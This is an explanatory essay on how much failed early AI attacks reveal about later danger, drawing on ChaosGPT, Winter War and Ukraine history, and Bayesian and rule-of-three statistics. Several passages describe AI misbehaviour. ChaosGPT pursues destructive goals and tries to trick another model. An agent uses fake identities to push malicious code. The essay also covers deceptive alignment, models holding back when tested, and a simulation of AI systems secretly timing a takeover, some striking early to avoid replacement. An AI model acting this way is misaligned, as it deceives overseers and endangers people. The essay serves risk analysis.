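# What early failures of AI systems reveal about their later danger

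## What people conclude from clumsy first attempts

When an AI system, or a person using one, tries to cause harm and fails, observers often conclude that the danger is small. People drew the same kind of conclusion about armies and weapons long before AI systems existed. It is sometimes correct, depending mostly on why the attempt failed and how much can change before the next one.

In April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out, gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the program, under the name ChaosGPT, searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It asked a second AI system to do more research,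 but that system replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it, failed, and went back to searching the web. Its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. A user who posted the video to an Auto-GPT chat group wrote that it was not funny, but Vice's reporter thought it was, "for now, at least".

The Soviet Union invaded Finland on 30 November 1939 with 450,000 troops, and Stalin expected to need no more than two weeks. By the end of December many Soviet divisions had lost up to 70 percent of their men. On 31 December the German General Staff wrote that the Russian "mass" was no match for a modern, well-led army. *Breaking the Mannerheim Line* (Gady, 2023) recounts that the Soviet high command then gave a new commander, Semyon Timoshenko, 25 days to prepare another offensive. His troops broke through the main Finnish defences in February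 1940, but the German General Staff never revised its assessment.

Eighteen months later the same army invaded the Soviet Union. The historian Megargee writes in *Rejecting Catastrophe* that the German generals expected the campaign to take eleven to fourteen weeks, and disregarded how readily Soviet officers had learned from their mistakes in Finland. Seven weeks in, the chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote that "we have underestimated the Russian colossus". The Red Army's mistakes in Finland were only one cause of this underestimate. Megargee gives at least as much weight to racist contempt and to poor intelligence, which put the Red Army at 2 million men when it had over 5 million.

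The inference in the German assessment is a natural one: it failed, so it is not dangerous. ChaosGPT invites it too.

### Three claims in one

"It is not dangerous" can mean several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- **This system is harmless now.** ChaosGPT as it ran in April 2023, with that language model and those tools, could not hurt anyone.
- **This actor will stay harmless.** The actor is whoever stands behind the attempt, such as the user who set ChaosGPT's goals, or the Red Army.
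- **This class of systems will stay harmless.** ChaosGPT was an early AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal, instead of only answering. The class is AI agents in general, including those that nobody has built yet.

A failure is decent evidence that the present system is not dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* judged at the time that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons, which seems right. But one failure is not conclusive, because a system can have an ability and fail to show it if the instructions are bad or a tool breaks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) accordingly distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. Researchers call the effort to draw out a system's best performance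 elicitation, and one video demonstration involves little of it.

The claim about the actor also requires assuming that the actor will not change. Opening performance is how well an actor or system does in its first visible real-world attempts, and adaptation is change in methods, equipment or organisation in response to results. In Finland, the Red Army's opening performance was dreadful, but the army adapted quickly. *The Winter War (1939-1940)* (Quist, 2020), a thesis by a US Marine Corps officer, finds changes in strategy, operations and tactics in less than a month. Gady describes one of the simpler changes, in which a division rehearsed its assault three times on a life-size copy of the Finnish positions.

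The German verdict was a reasonable account of the army's first month. Halder was still complaining in August 1941 that the new Soviet divisions had inferior equipment and often poor tactical leadership. The Germans went wrong in concluding that they would easily beat an army because it fought badly, and in treating a description from one December as permanent.

The user behind ChaosGPT had an easier path to improvement than Timoshenko did. An army has to retrain its own people, while someone who runs an agent program can swap in a better language model when a company releases one, without having to learn anything. The next attempt could also come from someone else. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in 2023 that if someone eventually builds AI that can cause severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for that harm.

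ChaosGPT's failure is hardly evidence about AI agents as a class, because its two tweets could have been predicted both by someone who expected agents to become very dangerous within a few years and by someone who expected that they never would. By September 2026 the class had changed a good deal, as the title of PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) shows.

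People still draw comfort from failed attempts by these much stronger systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an agent under test that used fake identities to push malicious code into a public software project until a human reviewer refused it, and warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, wrote that the agents "still have some more learning to do" and took "some cold comfort" from that. Alspach distinguished the agents' current limits, which were the source of that comfort, from the improvement described in the headline, and did so better than the German General Staff did.

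### Why an attempt fails

An attempt can fail because the system is unable to carry it out or because it is not inclined to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The ChaosGPT episode included both kinds of failure. The main program lacked the capability to get anywhere near a weapon, and the second system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, was not inclined to help.

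Most testing has looked at capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that this leaves a gap, partly because researchers lacked a good mathematical model of propensities. The usual model of capability is one-directional: the further a system's ability exceeds the difficulty of a task, the likelier it is to succeed, so extra ability never hurts. Propensities do not work like that. In the model that Romero and colleagues use, each task has a lower bound *b<sub>l</sub>* and an upper bound *b<sub>u</sub>* for the trait in question, and a system does well when its own level of the trait, *θ*, lies between them:

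*b<sub>l</sub>* ≤ *θ* ≤ *b<sub>u</sub>*

A system can fail at a task well within its ability because it has too much or too little risk aversion, one of the 28 traits in the battery. A very cautious system may never start the task, and a reckless one may ruin it.

A failed attempt may come from a system that already has the necessary skill, and a modest change in its tendencies could turn the failure into a success. Such changes can be easy to make. Romero and colleagues describe moving a model up and down their scales just by changing its standing instructions. An observer who sees only that the attempt failed does not know whether the system lacked the skill or only the tendencies needed to succeed.

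Danger depends on capability relative to defences. A failed attempt reflects the gap between one attacker and one defence on one occasion, so a failure against a strong defence is poor evidence of what would happen against a weak one. In December 1939 the Red Army failed against Finnish troops who were fighting on their own ground, in one of the coldest winters on record there. ChaosGPT faced all the safeguards that keep nuclear weapons out of private hands, and it would have failed even if it had been far more capable.

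Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, observes that agents can overwhelm the internet's many weak defences just by using existing hacking methods faster than people do. Most stories of AI catastrophe assume a reasonably competent civilisation, so the AI in them has to be brilliant. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), instead considers what a moderately intelligent AI could do to a civilisation that responds badly to new technological threats. Even readers with a higher opinion of civilisation can accept that an AI needs less ability to cause harm when defences are poor.

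### Mistakes and deliberate harm

Early AI systems look harmless partly because so many of their failures are blunders, and it seems reasonable to expect fewer blunders as the systems improve. That improvement is a good reason to expect less of one kind of harm, but for the other kinds it is closer to a reason to expect more.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the harms of AI largely by who, if anyone, intends them. A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing that its output would do so. The paper's everyday example is a system that mistook a joke for real advice and suggested glue to make cheese stick to pizza. A more serious example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

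Misuse is harm that a person deliberately pursues with the help of an AI system. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of ends that its developer or user did not intend. Shah and colleagues define misalignment a little more narrowly, as harm that the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, though they stretch "knowingly" a long way. It covers any reason for the harmful output that is present in the system or its training, including reasons that the system cannot put into words. (They add a fourth category, structural risks, for harm that grows out of the interaction of many parties with no single one at fault.)

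Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so Shah and colleagues regard more capable systems as a major part of the remedy. They acknowledge that a single mistake by an agent can do far more damage than a wrong answer in a chat window, because an agent acts on the world. For example, an agent that sees only a hospital's digital records may miss what the staff told each other aloud, and act without that information. Mistakes may well become both rarer and more harmful. Even so, Shah and colleagues think it fairly implausible that a mistake alone would do severe harm, since ordinary safety engineering and defences against deliberate attack each catch most accidents. The exceptions they find most plausible are military uses and research that produces a dangerous technology without anyone realising it.

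A more capable AI system gives people who misuse it something like expert advice and a large workforce, and makes accomplices less necessary, so more people can do serious damage. Shah and colleagues do not claim that every effect favours the attacker. For instance, AI might help criminals evade surveillance, but it might equally help to counter the evasion. But existing protections took a long time to develop, and society will need time to adjust them.

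The form of misalignment that most concerns Shah and colleagues is deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-range goal that it knows its developers do not want, and deliberately disempowers people to reach it. To do this, a system must be able to plan and to appear harmless while its developers test it, and a weak system can do neither. Shah and colleagues thought it very likely that systems would gain the planning ability as they improved. They were much less sure that training would produce harmful long-range goals, which they considered anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

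Clumsiness in an early system can be a sign that later ones will be safer or more dangerous, depending on the goal. If an agent accidentally breaks something while doing honest work, a more capable successor will probably break less. But ChaosGPT's user had given it a destructive goal, and its incompetence was the main safeguard. A more capable system with the same goal would not have that safeguard.

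### Deep limits or a passing stage

The two broad positions on early failures mostly agree that a system poses little threat while it fails at everything, but they disagree about why it fails.

Some people conclude that early failures reveal deep limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis in hospital patients. It learned partly from whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis. That information was available in testing but is missing when a hospital needs the prediction, and the tool failed. People who hold this view consider such cases typical. They think success under test conditions overstates what AI can do in the world, where information is missing and small errors spoil the result. They can also point to the International AI Safety Report of February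 2026, which, as summarized in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, describes models that excel in complex contexts yet fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space. If a harmful plan needs twenty steps to go right, one persistent weakness may be enough to make it fail.

This is a serious argument, but the evidence for it can also be used against it. Tests that miss a system's faults can also miss its dangerous behaviour. *AI as Normal Technology* itself mentions "Sydney", the early Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations, a problem that testing had not revealed. It also predicts that methods for catching such problems will improve.

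The other reading is that early failures are a passing stage. *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, an online discussion, includes both views (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work). One participant grants that the first version will be full of bugs but replies that the first version is never the final one. Developers fix software and release it again, and on this view they may do so before anyone recognises the problem.

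People can hold this view without being impressed by current systems. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to run an espionage campaign. Arash Shaghaghi of the University of New South Wales said in Information Age's *World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI* that AI hacking was not at an inflection point, but that "the ground is shifting fast". An expert in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* saw cause for concern even if Anthropic had overstated how much the AI did by itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the trend behind such worries, reporting that cyber capabilities had doubled in six months in the company's evaluations.

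Another comment in the "buggy mess" discussion distinguishes the point at which an AI could escape and attempt to attack humanity from the point at which it could succeed. If success takes more capability than an attempt, AI systems between the two points would try and fail. People who believe in deep limits expect AI to stay in that range for a long time, perhaps forever. People who see a passing stage think a few generations of models might get through it. In hacking, the change from ChaosGPT's web searches to agents that break into systems unsupervised took little more than three years, which favours the second view. But hacking suits AI unusually well because the work is entirely digital, and Shah and colleagues expected AI to be particularly strong at it. Progress may not be as fast towards harm that requires a laboratory or a weapon.

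## How much one failed attempt says about later danger

A failed attempt should usually lower an observer's estimate of the danger, though often only slightly. The size of the change can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It depends on how likely the failure would have been if the danger were real, compared with how likely it would have been otherwise.

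Let *D* be the claim that this line of systems becomes dangerous within three years, where a line means a system together with its successors. Let *F* be the event that the first attempt fails. *P*(*D*) is the probability that an observer gives to *D* beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. *P*(*F* | *D*) is the probability of failure if *D* is true, and *P*(*F* | not *D*) is the probability of failure if *D* is false. After the failure, the probability of *D* is

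*P*(*D* | *F*) = *P*(*F* | *D*) × *P*(*D*) ÷ [*P*(*F* | *D*) × *P*(*D*) + *P*(*F* | not *D*) × *P*(not *D*)]

Suppose the prior is 40%. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) The first attempt will probably fail even in a line that later becomes dangerous, because *D* leaves three years for improvement. So let failure be 90% likely if *D* is true and 99% likely if it is false:

0.90 × 0.40 ÷ (0.90 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.60) = 0.36 ÷ 0.954 ≈ 0.38

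The estimate falls from 40% to about 38%. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 lines of systems, 400 will become dangerous. The first attempt fails in 360 of those 400 and in 594 of the 600 harmless lines. That makes 954 failures, of which 360 are in lines that will become dangerous.

A success would have raised the estimate to 87%, because it happens in 40 of the dangerous lines and only 6 of the harmless ones. A failure lowers the estimate much less, because failure was likely whether the line was dangerous or harmless.

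Suppose that skilled testers spend weeks trying to get the system to do the harmful thing, with the best tools and prompts they can find. That much effort would often expose a dangerous line, so assume the test fails with probability 40% if *D* is true and 95% if it is false. If the test fails, the estimate falls to 0.16 ÷ 0.73, or about 22%. Casual attempts would have to fail nine times in a row, independently, to lower it as far.

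Much of the disagreement about early failures is about *P*(*F* | *D*). Someone who expects dangerous systems to show their abilities early might put it at 60% instead of 90%, and the same casual failure would then lower the estimate of danger to 29%. That position is coherent, but it has to be supported by an argument about how dangerous systems develop, not just by the failure itself.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses odds to apply this reasoning to red-teaming, in which people attack an AI system to find its flaws. The odds of *D* after a failure are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, *P*(*F* | *D*) ÷ *P*(*F* | not *D*). In the example above, the ratio is 0.91 for the casual attempt and 0.42 for the full-effort test. A ratio of 1 would mean the failure was no evidence about *D*.

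How much a failed attack lowers the odds that a model is dangerous depends on how often the attack works on acceptable models as well as dangerous ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds of danger drop to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign instead works on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. To find out which kind of test they have, testers need to try it on a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. A model may also recognise the test and hold back, which would make the failure weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

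### A run of failures

One failed attempt is weak evidence that later attempts will fail, but a hundred might be strong evidence. The usual tool is the "rule of three". If something has never happened in *n* independent tries, one can be 95% confident that its probability per try is at most about 3/*n*.

The derivation is short. Let *p* be the probability that a single try succeeds. The probability that it fails is 1 − *p*, and the probability that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

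(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good for long runs and useless for very short ones:

| Failures in a row (*n*) | Exact 95% upper bound on *p* | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | (above 100%) |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

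A single failure, in other words, is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed their keyhole operations had no complications. The published series they reviewed included no major blood vessel injuries that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a larger series or 12 in 100 for a smaller one.

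The "95%" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run this clean would occur at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which an observer would need a prior and Bayes' rule to calculate.

Even a fairly long series of trials can miss a problem. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam in which a robot skill runs for 100 episodes and fails if any of them ends in a safety stop. A skill with a true stop rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing. One version of a skill for putting a phone on a stand passed with no stops and another failed with one, but that difference is only very weak evidence that their true stop rates differed.

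A clean record can be excellent evidence that a model doesn't often cause harm. Kaur calculates that a model which gives harmful output on 1% of prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without a harmful response. If the rate were 0.01%, the chance would be 95%. A clean record of that length is therefore weak evidence against rare harms, which may be the ones people fear most.

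A low success rate per try can also add up. After 100 failures the rate might still be 3%, which would produce about 30 successes in another 1,000 tries. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that a clean record limits the risk from an attacker's whole campaign only if we also have a model of the consequences of failure for the attacker. An attacker who goes to prison after a failure may not get a second try. But if each failure costs only a few cents of computing, an attacker with a 1% chance per try can try 300 times and have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

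### When the old count no longer applies

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, notes that the rule of three requires independent tries and a constant probability of success. Attempts to do harm with AI often meet neither condition.

The system may change. Engineers of self-driving cars know this problem well, because a car's software changes while the test miles accumulate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that the testing behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues likewise assume a constant failure rate only when the vehicle and its conditions stay the same. A hundred failures by last year's AI model put a bound only on that model's success rate. If the new model is more capable, the old bound is probably too low, and an observer who keeps using it will be too reassured.

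The user may change too. If a hundred beginners fail with a model, the bound calculated from their failures does not cover an expert using the same model. The old bound may also be too high if defenders fix the weakness that attackers were probing, or far too low if attackers move to a target with worse protection.

Evidence gathered before a change can still be useful afterwards. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how a car's record in one setting can support a claim about another, if we have some confidence that the new setting is no worse. Even then, extra miles in the old setting add less and less. Applying this approach to deliberate harm involving AI would mean assuming that the next system is no better at causing harm than the last. That is usually the point in dispute, so the old failures cannot settle it.

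The assumption that attempts are independent is just as doubtful. If a hundred copies of one model fail for the same reason, that is closer to one failure than to a hundred, and a single fix might turn them all into successes. Using models from different companies adds less independence than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

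Kaur gives a rough correction from survey statistics. If the tries come in clusters of *m* similar ones, and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a cluster resemble each other (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), then *n* tries are worth about

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With clusters of 25 and a *ρ* of only 0.1, 100 failures are worth about 29, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 3% to roughly 10%. Treating related failures as independent therefore makes a system look safer than the evidence warrants.

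### Why the first to try are often the worst prepared

The attempts that people see first come from whoever was willing to go first, and those attackers are unlikely to be typical.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, built a simple simulation of this. (Leeroy Jenkins is a video game player famous for charging in before the rest of his team was ready.) In the simulation, 1,000 AI systems all secretly plan to take over the world. Each must guess how many years it needs to gather resources before an attack would have, say, an 80% chance of success. The right answer is 10 years. The guesses follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds fall between 8 and 12. Each system attacks after preparing for as long as it guessed.

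Most of these plotters are roughly right about how much preparation they need. But the one with the lowest estimate attacks first, most often at about 3.8 years over many runs of the simulation. By then it has done less than 40% of the necessary preparation.

The result does not depend on anything peculiar to AI. The lowest of many random draws is usually far below the average, and it gets lower as the number of draws grows. According to Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the most extreme of *n* draws from a bell curve lies on average about

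(0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>

standard deviations from the middle, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 plotters this comes to 3.24 standard deviations, or 6.5 years, which puts the average first attack at 3.5 years. This agrees with titotal's figure, since 3.8 is the most common time and a few very early attacks pull the average down.

With 10 plotters, titotal found that the most likely time of the first attack moved to 7.5 years, and the attacker was still almost never ready. With 3, there was a decent chance of an attack on time. Since half of all guesses are too low, the chance that none of three plotters guesses too low is one in eight, against about one in a thousand for ten. (titotal thought that with three plotters an attack four or more years early was as likely as one on time, but the bell curve gives it a probability of only about 7%.)

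In another version, developers release the AI systems one after another over five years. The preparation a system actually needs falls from 10 years for the earliest to 1 year for the latest, and the standard deviation of the systems' guesses about it falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the first attack came after a median of 1.7 years, and the attacker was a median of 7.6 years premature. The early systems tended to attack first because they were worse at estimating and had a head start.

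If this is roughly how first attempts come about, the first one is likely to fail even if many systems could succeed later. *P*(*F* | *D*) in Bayes' rule is then close to 1, so the failure is very weak evidence of safety. An observer who treats the first attacker as typical will underestimate the others.

Both optimists and pessimists can accept this. titotal regards premature attacks as good news because a series of them would alarm people. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that any AI disaster that could serve as a warning will almost necessarily come from an AI much weaker than the one to fear, and advises against waiting for such a disaster. They disagree about how useful a clumsy attack would be as a warning, but neither treats its clumsiness as a sign that stronger systems will be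 clumsy too.

### Limits of the simulation

titotal calls the whole exercise speculation, and the result fails under some conditions. One is that there are very few plotters. Another is that capabilities grow quickly while early errors are small relative to the time needed. titotal ran a version over 50 years in which the preparation time fell from 100 years to 1 and the standard deviation from 10 years to 0.1. Even the most overconfident early system then planned to wait for decades, and a later, well-prepared system attacked first. When titotal cut the starting figure from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. titotal also grants that the argument would not work if an AI improved itself so rapidly that it went straight from harmless to overwhelming, but considers this extremely unlikely.

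The plotters might also correct for their own overconfidence. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse a similar problem among well-meaning agents, any one of whom can take an action that affects everyone. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a bad action to be good, the probability that at least one of *N* agents goes ahead is

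1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

When *p* is 16%, four agents are enough to raise the chance that at least one acts to about 50%. But an agent that understands the problem can require a larger estimated benefit before it acts, even without communicating with the others. In one example, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. A cautious AI could use the same reasoning to decide whether to attack.

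titotal replies that all of the plotters would have to be this careful, since one exception is enough. Some might also have a reason to go early even with an accurate estimate, because a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may prefer a small chance now to none later. This reply is persuasive for a large and varied population of systems, and much less so for a handful of similar ones.

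Similarity matters because titotal assumes that the plotters make their errors independently. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to models from three companies and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If the guesses of 1,000 plotters were that closely correlated, the average first attack would come after about 6.9 years, the same as with ten independent plotters. The true correlation is probably lower, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors look alike even where their forecasts differ.

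The simulation also assumes that the plotters' guesses are right on average, which is generous to them. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to estimate their chance of succeeding at coding tasks. One model predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested overestimated its success on coding tasks before attempting them, and that two of three model families showed no sign of improvement. Coding tasks are very different from taking over the world, and newer models may judge themselves better. But if plotters are overconfident on average, even a lone one will tend to attack too early, so titotal's conclusion no longer depends on there being many plotters.

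For people who misuse AI, titotal expects a weaker effect, since few people are seriously trying to take over the world. Many more would like to rob a bank or seize control of a company, so the first attempts at those should again come disproportionately from overconfident people.

The fact that somebody attacked is also evidence, even if the attack failed. The 40% prior in the earlier example has to include that fact already. If it does not, the attempt may matter more than the failure. Suppose an attempt is 30% likely if *D* is true and 10% likely if it is false. Then a failed attempt raises the estimate from 40% to about 65%, but an observer who considers only the failure will lower it.

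### Failures and successes that nobody sees

The record of past attempts is incomplete, and successes are more likely to be missing than failures. A failed attack often exposes itself, for example by setting off an alarm, while a successful theft of data may go unnoticed. As a result, the record makes attackers look less capable than they are.

Let *s* be the true share of attempts that succeed, *v<sub>S</sub>* the probability that observers learn of a success, and *v<sub>F</sub>* the probability that they learn of a failure. The share of successes among the attempts they know about is

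*s* × *v<sub>S</sub>* ÷ [*s* × *v<sub>S</sub>* + (1 − *s*) × *v<sub>F</sub>*]

Suppose 10 of 100 attempts succeed, and observers learn of 20% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. They know of 18 failures and 1 success, and conclude that about 5% of attempts succeed, which is about half the true figure. The error reverses for attacks that the attacker has to reveal, such as extortion. If observers learn of every success but still only 20% of the failures, they count 10 successes and 18 failures, and their estimate is 36%.

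The rule of three assumes that no attempt has succeeded, so hidden successes are particularly damaging to it. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. When a trial reports none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a survey in which nobody in a city reports a burglary. This is much better evidence that none occurred if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did. For AI, the reliability of a claim that no one has carried out some kind of attack depends on what share of companies and victims would have noticed and reported it.

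Failures also go unreported. Someone who asks a model for help with a crime, gets useless advice and gives up has no reason to tell anyone. *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* notes that when a study does not mention a side effect, it is often unclear whether it never occurred or the researchers never reported it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

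When observers don't know about some failures, they overestimate how dangerous each attempt is. If they know of 20 failures and no successes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15% on the chance that an attempt succeeds, but if there were really 200 failures, the bound should be 1.5%. Observers also underestimate how many people are trying and how much practice those people have had. For example, an attacker who fails nineteen times in private and then succeeds seems to outsiders to have succeeded on the first try.

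## How armies improve after a bad start

How well a failed attempt predicts the next one depends on how much the attacker changes in between. Armies are useful for studying this because they fail on a large scale, leave records, and often have to try again within months. Some improved quickly, others repeated the same mistakes for years, and many lost the war before it was clear whether they would improve.

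### The learning loop

An army that improves during a war repeats roughly the same cycle many times. Its soldiers fight and report honestly on what happened. Staff officers work out why it happened and pass the lessons to units that weren't there. Those units retrain and re-equip, then test the changes in combat. The military analyst Dara Massicot lists five steps in *How Russia Recovered*: gaining combat experience, analysing it, recommending changes, spreading the recommendations and carrying them out.

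Much of what soldiers learn never spreads beyond the people who learned it. Early in the invasion of Ukraine, Russian soldiers traded advice through social networks and self-published manuals. Massicot warns that such lessons often disappear unless the larger organisation collects them.

In *Mars Adapting*, Frank Hoffman argues that an armed service's capacity to learn depends on its leadership, organisational culture, learning mechanisms and dissemination mechanisms. Learning mechanisms are routines for finding things out, such as the after-action review, in which a unit goes over what it has just done. Dissemination mechanisms spread the findings to everyone else. The Strategy Bridge's *Learning in Conflict* lists training, education and doctrine (an army's official guidance on how to fight) as typical dissemination mechanisms. It adds that outside help is useful only if the institution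 accepts it.

Hoffman tests this scheme on four American campaigns. One is the submarine war against Japan, which began badly even though the submarines were very good. Kuehn (2021) writes in *Adaptation and the School of War*, a review of the book, that one kind of problem often hid deeper ones, and that much of the improvement came from individual crews and their captains. The best-known example is the Mark 14 torpedo. It ran too deep, which hid the unreliability of its magnetic detonator, which in turn hid a fault in its contact detonator. The navy didn't fix all three problems until late 1943. After the first repair made little difference, an observer could easily have concluded that the submarines were no good, although two more repairs would make them very dangerous.

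### Where the loop breaks

Any of the steps can fail, and the first requires the people who have the experience to survive. Michael Kofman writes in *The Next Russia Threat* (2026) that many of the Russian officers who knew how to run a large attack have died in Ukraine, and that the army will need years to replace what they knew.

People write inaccurate reports when honesty is dangerous for them. *Russia's Selective Adaptation*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a military system that punishes people for reporting bad news. Officers tailor information for their superiors, pad logistics figures to conceal shortfalls, and keep personnel records that do not match what is happening in the fighting. Headquarters then bases its plans on inaccurate information about its own army.

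Good reports don't help much either if their readers have already made up their minds. In *Military Adaptation in War*, the historian Williamson Murray (2009) finds that nearly every army enters a war with a picture of what the fighting will be like, and that this picture is always wrong to some degree. Most armies try to impose it on the war anyway, and change only after heavy losses. By the summer of 1915, some British commanders understood that a long artillery bombardment could not succeed unless the guns concentrated their fire. Douglas Haig, who soon became their commander-in-chief, refused to accept this until 1918.

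Armies find it hard to adapt partly because they need obedience. Murray points out that discipline and respect for superiors hold soldiers together in battle, but adaptation requires subordinates who question what their superiors believe. Armies that assessed their peacetime exercises honestly tended to adapt faster once a war began.

An army can also draw the wrong lesson from failure. Before 2022, Russia created joint headquarters to make its ground, air and naval forces work together. Kofman recounts that Russia failed to use them as intended in Ukraine and then abolished them, leaving the branches less integrated than before.

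Sometimes an army's analysts learn lessons that do not reach its troops. Massicot writes that after the wars in Afghanistan and Syria, the Russian military's new knowledge stayed with the small groups that had fought there. In the present war, Russian research on combat medicine has advanced considerably, yet field hospitals reuse syringes and HIV infections among frontline soldiers are surging.

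The final step is a test against an opponent who has also been learning. Over the winter of 1916–17 the French army greatly changed how it attacked, but the German army it then faced had, as Murray describes, made equally radical changes to how it defended. An army may therefore improve a good deal and still get the same result, unlike a factory, which usually benefits from better methods because its product does not resist.

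### Adaptation and innovation

Military scholars disagree about how deeply armies can change during a war. Stephen Peter Rosen, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Winning the Next War* that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), by the Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko, summarises the reasoning. A new way of fighting needs steady support from senior leaders and long careers for the unconventional officers who believe in it, which often takes decades. War brings too much urgency and risk for this, so armies mostly adjust what they already have. Murray similarly says that innovators in peacetime have time but may lack resources, and that the reverse is true in war.

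Zhuiko thinks Rosen was right about the industrial age but that the limits he described no longer apply. Ukraine began the full-scale war using commercial drones as a stopgap against larger Russian forces. In February 2024, after two years of fighting, it made its drone forces a separate branch of the military. RUSI takes nearly the opposite view, that no military has ever fundamentally transformed its organisation during a large conventional war.

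Both could be right about different things. Drones are cheap, companies outside the army were already improving them, and a unit can find out within days whether a new one works. None of this is true of trust between a general and a lieutenant. Rosen's rule also matters less when an army can copy another. Kofman notes that Russia copied Ukraine in setting up a drone branch, which spared it much of the work of inventing one.

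### Russia's first year in Ukraine

Russia performed poorly at the start of its 2022 invasion partly because of decisions it had made years earlier. Kofman (2024), in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023*, explains that about a third of the Russian military were conscripts, whom it could not legally send to fight abroad outside wartime. Many units were also short of people. As a result, only about 30 to 40 percent of the ground, airborne and naval infantry forces were available to supply troops for the invasion.

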